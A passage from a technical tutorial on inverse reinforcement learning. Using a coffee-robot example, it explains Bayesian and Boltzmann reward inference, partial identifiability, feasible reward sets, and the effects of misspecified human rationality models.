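If the operator takes route B on every trip, the maximum-entropy method keeps raising its estimate of the laptop penalty without limit, because a higher penalty always fits the trips slightly better. A prior, meaning a belief about which rewards are plausible before seeing any evidence, can keep the estimate finite.

A year before the taxi study, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presented a method based on priors. The method extends the calculation for the two routes to every possible reward function. The prior can reflect the type of task. If only a few states are likely to matter, it can concentrate rewards near zero. If the task has a goal, it can favour low rewards in most states and high ones in a few. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that when the expert's policy is flawless and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm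 gives the same answer as choosing the most probable reward under a prior that concentrates rewards near zero. The earlier algorithm therefore relied on an unstated assumption about which rewards are plausible.

A robot cannot list every reward function, so the method samples them. It moves at random between neighbouring candidates, spending more time on the more probable ones, and then averages those it has visited. In simulated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, its reward estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less true reward.

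This method models a person as choosing one action at a time. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(α·Q\*), where α has the same role as β, and Q\* is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action and acting as well as possible from then on. Ziebart and colleagues object that this can favour some routes for no good reason. Suppose three equally good roads lead to a destination, and two of them share their first stretch. A model of whole trajectories gives each road a probability of one third, but a model of single actions gives 50% to the separate road and 25% to each of the others, because the driver first chooses between two turnings. In their taxi data, the whole-trajectory model predicted slightly better: its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 77% for the single-action model.

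Once the robot has a probability for each reward, it must choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward. After one trip by route B, the robot's average laptop cost is 0.89 × 5, or about 4.4. Suppose the table then changes so that avoiding the laptop adds 3 to the length of the trip. The robot takes the detour, because 3 is less than 4.4. Before it saw the operator's trip, its average was 2.5, so it would have gone past the laptop.

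Averaging discards information about how sure the robot is. A robot that is 89% sure of a penalty of 5 behaves the same as one that is certain of a penalty of 4.4. Neither would ask the operator, although asking could help the unsure robot.

### Comparisons, corrections and other choices

Besides demonstrations, a robot can learn from people saying which of two attempts they prefer, pushing its arm aside or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from a set of options. To interpret a choice, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The link from options to behaviour, called the grounding function, is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories and cannot directly score a push or a sentence.

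| What the person does | Choice set | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Every trajectory the arm could follow | That trajectory |
| Compares two routes | The two routes on show | The chosen route |
| Pushes the arm | Every push possible at that moment | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or finishing the planned trajectory |
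| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that would make sense here | Any trajectory that fits the words, all equally likely |

With these two pieces in place, the Boltzmann formula applies to every row. For a comparison it has only two terms in the denominator:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = exp(β·r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β·r(ξ₁)) + exp(β·r(ξ₂))]

Researchers call this the Bradley-Terry formula, after Bradley and Terry's 1952 article on paired comparisons. Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)])), so only the difference between the two returns matters. With β = 1, a person picks a route that is better by 2 points 88% of the time. The two-route calculation would therefore give the same result if the operator had watched the robot perform both routes and picked B.

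A real demonstrator has far more than two options, so a demonstration usually rules out more rewards than a comparison does. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths to the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that it should avoid the rug but learns nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates that path instead, the robot also learns that the goal matters, because the person could have stopped somewhere else.

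A robot can infer a reward from an operator's physical corrections. Suppose a robot arm is moving along a path near a laptop, and the operator pushes it sideways, away from the laptop. The robot works out how the whole path would change if it bent smoothly through the new position, then compares that path with those that other pushes would have produced. Not pushing is one of the options, so the robot also treats it as evidence when the operator lets the arm continue past the laptop. This is reasonable if the operator is watching, but misleading if they are on the phone.

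A robot can use the same reasoning to interpret instructions. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey literally by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said something else, so a robot that considers what else the person could have said can infer that it should go somewhere.

Because every kind of feedback yields a probability, the robot can combine them by multiplying the probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. This assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known. The robot can also use these probabilities to work out which kind of feedback would be most informative next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning.

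Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the Boltzmann formula. If the robot assumes only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available, the formula gives the most evenly spread probabilities that fit this assumption. A wider margin means a lower β. This is a good reason to use the formula as a default when the robot knows nothing else about the person, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes really follow this pattern.

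The robot also has to assume which options the person was choosing from, known as the choice set. Except in comparisons, it has to guess them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) found that a bad guess can, in extreme cases, lead the robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

### What a reward adds to copying

Unlike copied behaviour, a learned reward can guide a robot in situations that nobody demonstrated. In one of Abbeel and Ng's tests, an agent had to cross a grid of 128 by 128 squares in which a few regions carried rewards. An imitator repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert before, and acted at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than the reward learner to approach the expert's performance, because the reward learner had to estimate only 64 numbers, one for each region. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*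 (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a model that learns how much taxi drivers value types of road rather than individual roads, so it can make predictions for streets where a driver has never been.

This advantage depends on having roughly the right weights. Matching the demonstrations does not ensure that, because many rewards fit the same behaviour in one place but lead to different behaviour in another. Suppose the operator's penalty for passing the laptop is 5 points and the robot infers 2.5. On the original table, both would choose route B. But if a detour around the laptop carries a penalty of 3 points, the robot would go past the laptop and the operator would not. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not cover this case because it applies only to the surroundings in which the expert gave the demonstrations.

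A reward can also fail because its features do not carry over to new situations. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) describe a robot that watches people keep coffee away from a laptop. It may learn to avoid laptops when people actually want to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. The robot would then behave correctly around laptops but not around a tablet. Even a robot that has learned the right preference may meet an object it has no data on. A reward function trained on packing a paintbrush into a bag might give modelling clay an arbitrary score, even though both are art supplies. In these cases a learned reward has no advantage over copying behaviour and may be worse, because a robot that plans with a wrong score can end up further from anything a person demonstrated.

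### Choosing the features

A designer usually writes the list of features and is bound to miss some of what a user cares about. A listed feature can also mean different things to different users. Bobu (2023) notes in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that what counts as "close" varies between people and settings.

Bobu and colleagues turn this into a problem with a formal definition. A representation is the set of quantities that someone uses to judge a situation. The person has one, φ_H, and the robot has another, φ_R. Their measure of alignment between the two is

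alignment = −min_F Σ ‖F·φ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·(number of quantities in φ_R)

F is a table of weights that translates the robot's quantities into the person's, and the sum runs over all the situations they might face. The first term is the error that remains after the best possible translation. If the operator thinks about the distance to anything that water would ruin, and the robot measures only the distance to the laptop, no translation can recover the operator's quantity once a tablet is on the table. The second term penalises long lists of quantities, because if a robot measures fifty irrelevant things, some will match the demonstrator's behaviour by chance. The designer sets the strength of this penalty with λ.

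The translation has to be a plain weighted sum because a more complicated one would take too much human data to learn. A camera image may contain everything the operator cares about, but a robot cannot compute "too close to the laptop" as a weighted sum of pixel values. Raw images are complete but poorly aligned by this measure.

The definition is more useful for comparing designs than for computation, since nobody can observe φ_H directly. The few experiments that Bobu and colleagues found used stand-ins for φ_H. In one, features that people had taught a robot one at a time gave about a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but when the taught features were noisy, the error was about the same as with no features. In another, a compressed representation trained partly on human task data was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In their survey, better alignment generally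 takes more human effort, whether people list features, teach them or collect more demonstrations.

GIFT (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) is meant to save that effort by having a language model supply the missing generalisation. During training, the language model receives demonstrations along with trajectories that the person did not prefer, such as the shortest path through the same scene. Both are given as feature values, with a description of what each feature measures. The model then writes a short statement of intent that would explain the difference, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". Separately, the robot learns an ordinary weighted-sum reward by maximum-entropy IRL.

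The robot keeps this reward unchanged when it later encounters new objects. The language model classifies each new object as relevant or irrelevant to the stated intent. Modelling clay, for example, is relevant to "pack art supplies" but not to "set aside painting supplies". When scoring the scene, the robot treats a relevant object as its counterpart from training, so a tablet counts as a laptop, and treats an irrelevant object as a distractor.

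Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They measured how often the reward was higher for the trajectory that the person would prefer from a pair. The alternatives matched objects by their appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking the language model without giving it an intent. GIFT beat the best of these by 20% on packing a backpack and storing items in a drawer, and by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. Intent helps avoid the simpler methods' mistakes, such as matching a toothbrush to a paintbrush or a paper ring to a diamond one because they look alike and have similar descriptions. On a physical robot arm, with intents inferred from demonstrations on that arm, GIFT correctly gave higher rewards for packing the clay and for storing a phone as a valuable.

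These results are good evidence that a statement of purpose generalises better than surface similarity, but weaker evidence that the purpose was the operator's own. In the simulated tests, the researchers wrote the reward function that produced the preferences. Each preference had a single clear intent that fits in a short phrase, and language models are good at guessing intents of that kind. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may state an intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT cannot abstain when the intent is uncertain. GIFT also treats everything as either relevant or irrelevant, so a cheap calculator that counts as water-sensitive gets the same protection as the laptop, whatever the operator thinks it is worth.

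GIFT also starts from a list of named objects, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to extract from its camera images, perhaps with errors. Reward models that score video directly don't need this list, but nobody can simply look up which features they use.

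## Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

A robot usually cannot work out its operator's reward function from demonstrations, because many reward functions would have produced exactly the same behaviour. This is true even if the robot measures everything the operator cares about, has a correct human model and has watched an unlimited number of demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes such a reward as partially identifiable. It also points out that the robot may not need the exact reward, since a wrong one does no harm if it leads to the same actions. The differences between rewards that fit the demonstrations matter only if they affect what the robot does later.

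### Demonstrations in a room without a laptop

Suppose the operator of the coffee robot gives every demonstration in a room that has no laptop. The robot then records the same value for "distance from the laptop" at every step, say the maximum of 1, so every ten-step route has a total of 10 for that feature. In the maximum-entropy formula, the laptop weight θ₃ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor:

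P(ξ) = exp(10θ₃)·exp(rest of the return of ξ) / [exp(10θ₃)·Σ exp(rest of the return of ξ′)]

The factor cancels, so θ₃ could be anything. Further demonstrations in that room will not help.

Now someone puts a laptop on the table. If the robot has learned the other three weights correctly, the three routes from the earlier example score 51 + θ₃ (straight over the laptop), 44 + 8θ₃ (round it on the person's side) and 60 + 6θ₃ (round it on the far side).

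| Learned weight for distance from the laptop | Route the robot takes |
|---|---|
| Below −1.8 | Straight over the laptop |
| Between −1.8 and 8 | Far side |
| Above 8 | Person's side |

The operator's own weight is 2, so any value in the middle row is good enough. But the demonstrations fit the other two rows equally well.

Features that always vary together cause a similar problem. If the laptop is on the person's lap in every demonstration, the distance to the laptop always equals the distance to the person, and the robot can learn only that the two weights add up to 5. It might give the laptop a weight of 5 and the person a weight of 0. This would make no difference until the person put the laptop down and walked away.

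### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

Other ambiguities remain even if every feature varies. The simplest is that the reward may be constant. If every action in every state earns the same amount, all policies are equally good, so whatever a demonstrator does is optimal. A robot that assumes a flawless demonstrator can therefore never rule out the possibility that the demonstrator has no preferences. A Boltzmann model does rule this out, because a person with a constant reward would choose at random. But adding a constant to some other reward may still not change the data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this for people who compare short clips by their total reward. If two clips are both five steps long, an extra point per step adds 5 to each, and the comparison comes out the same. Yet the extra point matters in a task that ends when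 the robot finishes, because the robot can then earn more by taking longer to make the coffee.

The scale of the reward is also ambiguous, since halving β and doubling every weight gives the same choices. Inferring the reward and the human model together from those choices does not resolve this. The ambiguity is harmless if the robot only has to pick the best route, since doubling every score does not change the ranking. It matters if a designer later adds a fixed penalty for energy use or combines the rewards of two people.

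Potential shaping is less obvious. It changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ assigns an arbitrary number, called a potential, to each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the coffee robot can stop at a lid dispenser on its way to the person. If the dispenser has a potential of 100 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for moving to the dispenser goes up by 90 and the reward for leaving it goes down by 100. The decrease comes one step later, so it counts for 0.9 × 100 = 90 and cancels the increase.

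The same happens along any trajectory. The robot gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving, so the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This change is the same for every policy that starts there, so their ranking stays the same. (If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of 0, or the leftover potential would favour some endings over others.) An engineer who inspected the shaped reward might conclude that the operator cares a lot about lids, when the operator may hardly care about them.

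Finally, if the outcome of an action is partly random, behaviour depends only on the average reward over the possible outcomes. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ are indistinguishable if, for every state s and action a,

Σ P(s′|s,a)·r₁(s,a,s′) = Σ P(s′|s,a)·r₂(s,a,s′)

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of ending up in s′. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. It also allows any reward at all for an outcome that never happens. If the operator gives every demonstration with a sealed cup, the learned reward for spilling coffee could be hugely positive without affecting the fit.

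### The feasible reward set

A robot can keep track of the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour under the robot's model of the human, instead of picking one reward. For the flawless operator who takes route B, the set consists of all laptop penalties of at least 2.

For larger problems, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give the set for one optimal demonstrator in the form of a linear program, meaning a set of linear equations and inequalities that standard software can solve. Let d(s,a) be the share of time the demonstrator spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let μ₀(s) be the probability of starting in s. A reward r is feasible if one can find a number v(s) for each state such that

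v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·v(s′) for every state s and action a, and

(1 − γ)·Σ μ₀(s)·v(s) = Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a).

The inequality makes v(s) at least as large as the return that any policy could earn from s. The equation requires the demonstrator to earn that much on average from the start, so no other policy can do better. The factor 1 − γ is there because the shares d add up to 1. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which removes the ambiguity of scale. The constant reward still satisfies every condition, and a solver may return it unless the designer adds a further criterion. (They extend the set to several imperfect demonstrators by letting each fall short of the best return by a stated amount.)

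An equivalent form shows how large the set is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write every feasible reward as

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) − c(s,a)

where V(s) can be any number for each state, and c(s,a) is 0 for actions the demonstrator takes and any non-negative number for the rest. The terms in V are potential shaping again, with V in place of −Φ. The cost c is how much worse an action is than the best one available. On a grid of 100 squares with five actions, a reward consists of 500 numbers. An optimal demonstrator who visits every square leaves 100 values of V and 400 costs to choose, so the demonstrations limit the range of the 500 numbers without fixing any of them.

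A demonstrator who makes mistakes in a known way reveals much more than a flawless one. Under the Boltzmann model, the gap in value between the best action and another is the logarithm of how many times more often the person takes the best action, divided by β. In the two-route example with a laptop penalty of 5, the operator takes route B 95.3% of the time and route A 4.7%. The logarithm of 95.3/4.7 is about 3, which matches the difference between the two returns. A flawless operator would take route B every time, so the robot could not tell whether route A was slightly worse or disastrous. On the grid, the Boltzmann operator's choice frequencies determine all 400 gaps, leaving only the 100 values of V unknown.

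### How much ambiguity each human model leaves

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which rewards remain consistent with a person's behaviour under the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. In the third model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. This model is a later form of Ziebart's maximum-entropy approach that handles random outcomes properly.

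| Human model | Changes to the reward that demonstrations cannot reveal | What the robot can still recover in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The best policies |
| Boltzmann, with β known | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy, with the size of the bonus known | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

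If β or the size of the bonus is unknown, the scale of the reward is ambiguous too, but the ranking does not change. Under the last two models, the ambiguity is therefore harmless for a robot that works in exactly the environment where it learned.

Under the optimal model, the robot recovers the best policies only if the demonstrator shows every optimal action, including ties. Except in trivial cases, it cannot work out how the remaining policies compare. For example, an operator who always sends the cup round the far side doesn't show whether the person's side is better than going over the laptop, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them if somebody puts a box on the far side.

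### Why the ambiguity matters in a new environment

The guarantees in the table hold for one set of dynamics and one discount factor. Skalse and Abate illustrate what can go wrong with an agent on a grid whose floor is slippery during the demonstrations. When the agent tries to move right, it ends up one square to the right, or diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Here are two rewards, with invented numbers, that fit their example:

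| Where the agent ends up | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up and right | 1 | 2 |
| Down and right | 1 | 2 |
| Average for trying to move right on the slippery floor | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for moving right on a dry floor | 1 | −1 |

Moves to the left earn the opposite amounts, and moves straight up or down earn 0. On the slippery floor the two rewards are equivalent, and an agent maximising either would head right. On a dry floor, where the agent always lands where it aims, it would head left if it had the second reward.

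A different discount factor has a similar effect through potential shaping. The two changes at the lid dispenser cancelled because the later loss of 100 points, discounted by 0.9, equalled the gain of 90. If the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.95, the loss counts for 95, so the changes take a net 5 points off the value of stopping for a lid. If the stop is worth 2 points to the operator, the robot values it at −3 and leaves the lid off.

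Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are always possible. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, the largest difference possible. Under all three human models, any demonstrated behaviour fits pairs of rewards whose difference in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This holds even if the dynamics differ in only one state, or if the discount factor changes slightly in an environment where actions affect what happens next.

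These are worst cases, and some require strange rewards. If the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.901, the potential at the dispenser must exceed 2,000 to outweigh a 2-point benefit. Few people would think such a reward plausible for carrying coffee. The theorems show that demonstrations in one environment cannot guarantee good behaviour in another, but they do not show how often a sensible algorithm would fail.

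### Adding demonstrations or assumptions

The most direct remedy is to demonstrate in several environments. Skalse and colleagues cite two earlier papers, including *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that reduced ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. In the grid example, a single trip on a dry floor would distinguish the two rewards. In the coffee example, seeing a flawless operator take the far side with a laptop present narrows θ₃ to between −1.8 and 8, and different layouts could narrow it further. But somebody has to know what to vary, and an operator who never thinks of bringing in a laptop will not produce that demonstration.

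Comparisons work similarly. If a reward is a weighted sum, each judgement that one option is better than another adds a linear inequality on the weights. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on pairs that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and require a larger margin between the scores of the better and worse options. In tests on language models trained to produce less toxic text, this recovered rewards closer to the known ones than standard methods did. They also prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of feasible rewards. But unless something limits the size of the weights, a margin excludes few of the possible rankings, because doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing how the options rank.

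Restricting the features removes much of the ambiguity without further data. The coffee robot's reward is a weighted sum of four measurements of the current state, so it cannot give different scores to different outcomes of the same action, as in the grid example, and it generally cannot represent potential shaping either. The remaining ambiguity is mostly in the reward's scale and the weights of features that did not vary across the demonstrations. However, the restriction may exclude the operator's true reward.

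A prior makes strange rewards improbable instead of ruling them out. Skalse and Abate note that if true rewards tend to be simple and the algorithm looks for simple ones, the learned reward may be close to the true one with high probability. That depends on being able to tell the simple rewards apart, and a wrong reward can also be simple, such as one that gives the laptop a weight of 0.

A designer who knows nothing about the operator also has no obvious neutral prior to use. Ramachandran and Amir suggested treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can favour some policies before the robot has seen any behaviour. Suppose a robot can stay at the table for ever, or go to the kitchen and do one of two jobs there for ever. Each of the four actions has its own reward, drawn at random from that range, and γ is 0.9. Going to the kitchen is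 the better choice 65% of the time, because the better of two random jobs tends to beat a single one. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct priors that make every policy equally likely to be optimal, or, for the noisy models, equally likely to be the one demonstrated. But these priors depend on the environment, which makes them odd as beliefs about a person, whose wishes presumably do not change with the layout of the kitchen. Lazzati and Metelli use them as a mathematical tool and do not assume that anyone's reward follows them.

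### Choosing from the rewards that remain

If the robot has to act before it can learn more, it needs a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. Many algorithms in effect pick an arbitrary one. If the laptop weight is unknown, such an algorithm could pick −3, and the robot would move straight over the laptop.

Lazzati and Metelli propose the centroid, which is the average of all the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. As with Ramachandran and Amir's average reward, maximising it gives the lowest average loss. If the demonstrator is optimal, the centroid, after rescaling, is 1 for each action they took and 0 for the other actions in the states they visited. In states they never visited, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm gives all actions the same score. Under maximum causal entropy, the centroid is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes action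 a in state s.

These formulas contain only a record of what the demonstrator did. Lazzati and Metelli tested them on a 10-by-10 grid by reversing the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies mostly chose the demonstrator's original actions, much like a policy designed to copy the demonstrator directly. In the coffee example, a robot that had never seen a laptop would have no reason to prefer any particular action near one. The centroid may well be the best choice for a robot with no other information, but it lacks most of the advantage that learned rewards were supposed to have over copying. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers found errors when they used the logarithmic reward in new environments. Their own method so far works only for problems small enough to list every state.

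A more cautious rule is to minimise the worst possible loss, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose the laptop weight could be anywhere from −5 to 5 and the robot must commit to one route. It could lose up to 34 points by going straight over the laptop, 42 by passing on the person's side and 16 by passing on the far side, so it takes the far side. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss, here 16, the uninformativeness of the data for the task. A robot could use this number to decide whether to act or to ask the operator first.

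The robot's choice depends heavily on the limits on the weight, though. If the range were −20 to 5, taking the far side could lose 91 points, and the robot would go straight over the laptop. Without any limits, the worst-case loss can be infinite whatever the robot does. The calculation also assumes that the operator's true reward is in the feasible set, which is guaranteed only if the robot's model of the human is correct.

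## What wrong assumptions about human rationality do to the learned reward

In the two-route example, the robot assumed that the operator's rationality parameter β was 1. When the operator took route A, past the laptop, the robot's belief that they cared about the laptop fell from 0.5 to 0.05. But suppose the operator has never guided an arm before and often ends up on a route they did not intend, so β is really 0.1. This operator takes route A on 42.6% of trips if they care about the laptop and on 55.0% if they don't. One trip past the laptop is then weak evidence, and the belief should fall only to 0.426 / (0.426 + 0.550) ≈ 0.44.

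More demonstrations do not correct the mistake. Over 100 trips, an operator who cares about the laptop would take route A about 43 times and route B about 57.

| Evidence | Belief that the laptop matters, using the correct β of 0.1 | Belief using a β of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One trip by route A | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 43 trips by route A and 57 by route B | 0.95 | Less than 0.001 |

With the correct β, each trip by route A multiplies the odds that the operator cares by 0.77, and each trip by route B multiplies them by 1.28, so the small majority of B trips gradually raises the odds. With a β of 1, the multipliers are 0.05 and 8. About 1.4 trips by route B are then needed to cancel one trip by route A, which is more than the small majority provides, and the robot becomes almost certain, wrongly, that the operator doesn't care.

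Since β only multiplies the weights, a wrong β would do no harm if the robot could rescale the whole reward. A robot that had to learn both penalties could fit the operator's trips with 0.1 per unit of length and 0.5 for the laptop, which rank every route as the true penalties do. But this robot's length penalty is fixed at 1, and it can choose only 0 or 5 for the laptop. Even if it could choose any laptop penalty, it would settle on 2.3 instead of 5, and would pass the laptop whenever avoiding it added 3 units of length. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wrong β is harmless if the rescaled weights stay within the robot's limits. The paper also considers people whose behaviour fits a reward close to their true one but not the true one itself, in which case no number of demonstrations removes the error.

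*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found in simulated grid worlds that overestimating β tends to be worse than underestimating it. The paper's explanation is that if a person makes a choice that loses them g points, the robot's model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βg) under the true reward. An operator who cares about the laptop but takes route A anyway loses 3 points. A robot that assumes a β of 1 gives this choice a probability of about 5%, while one that assumes a β of 5 gives it less than one in three million and practically rules out the true reward. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward is always among those that fit best, however low the assumed β. A low β mostly makes the robot slow to draw conclusions, but it can still distort a reward that has no upper limit. If the operator's β were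 1 and the robot assumed 0.1, it would eventually put the laptop penalty at 32.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β by giving the person a few tasks with a known reward, seeing how often they fall short, and using the β that fits best. In simulations, this worked about as well as knowing the true β. The value of β also affected which kind of feedback was most useful. Jeon and colleagues had found that a robot should start with demonstrations and move on to comparisons, but with very unreliable people, comparisons were more informative from the start.

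### Separating what people want from how they choose

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that a robot without calibration tasks cannot infer both the operator's reward and the operator's quirks, such as β, from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot observes only the policy π, and a pair fits the evidence if p(R) = π.

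Every possible reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. For an operator who always takes route A, the candidates include these:

| What the operator wants | How the operator chooses |
|---|---|
| A short trip, with no concern for the laptop | Picks the best route |
| A trip that avoids the laptop | Wrongly believes that route A is well clear of it |
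| Nothing in particular | Takes route A whatever they want |
| To perform exactly the actions they perform | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| The longest trip possible | Picks the worst route |

If a demonstrator is perfectly rational, a robot can narrow down their possible reward functions by watching them in more environments. If the robot doesn't know how the demonstrator plans, more observations may not narrow the possibilities at all, since a suitable planner can reconcile a reward function with each new observation. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

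A preference for the simplest explanation cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair of planner and reward. Any program that generates a fitting pair can also generate the policy, with one extra step that applies the planner to the reward, so the simplest pair cannot be much shorter than a description of the policy alone. The third and fourth rows of the table need little more than that description, so they are among the simplest explanations available. The last row puts a minus sign in front of the first row's reward and planner, which adds almost nothing to its length.

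A realistic account of a person is probably much longer. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include many such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture, but the problem of opposites does not depend on it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

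They conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation. People must share assumptions like these, since they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. The argument does not show that the assumptions have to be elaborate. For example, assuming Boltzmann-rationality with a positive β is enough to exclude an operator who always picks the worst route. But it is hard to find assumptions strong enough to exclude the absurd explanations and weak enough to be true of real people.

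### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, because someone who always seeks the worst outcome could also plan consistently. So they also assumed either that the robot knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

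Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the robot knows the rewards for some tasks, it first trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks. It then keeps the network fixed and searches for rewards that make the network reproduce the person's behaviour in the other tasks. If the robot knows none of the rewards, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

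The demonstrators were also simulated. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. Five had biases, such as giving in to a smaller reward along the way or underestimating the chance of slipping, and another six were noisy versions of these.

| How the robot treats the demonstrator | Average share of the best possible reward |
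|---|---|
| Assumes they are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes they are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learns their planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. This version correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Its planner and reward together fitted the behaviour very well, but the reward was nearly worthless.

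Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed, because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. When they replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed an optimal person, the robot earned 98% of the possible reward with the optimal demonstrator, compared with 87% for a network trained on known rewards. They think this loss of accuracy is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. The exact planner did better with all six noiseless demonstrators, including the biased ones, but the learned planner did better with five of the six noisy ones. With two of those, the exact planner earned less than 9%. Real people are both noisy and biased, so the noisy demonstrators are the more relevant comparison, and the results favor learning more than Shah and colleagues suggest.

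The assumptions are still demanding. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations, and they acknowledge that people's biases probably differ between tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops the planner and trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind it, so that the network learns to infer the reward directly from behaviour. This method scored close to the maximum on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues and also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks with very poor demonstrations. With enough data, it makes the best possible use of the behaviour, provided that people behave the same way later as they did in training.

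That condition may be hard to meet. The obvious way to obtain behaviour with a known reward is to tell people what to aim for, but someone following a researcher's instructions may behave differently from someone pursuing their own wishes at home. These examples also replace one set of normative assumptions with another, because somebody has to decide what the people in them wanted.

### Which errors each human model tolerates

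If every model of human behavior is somewhat wrong, we need to know how wrong one can be before the learned reward misleads the robot. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) answers this question for a robot with unlimited demonstrations.

| Robot's human model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged |
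|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person's most frequent action in every state is the best one | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong size for the bonus for unpredictability |

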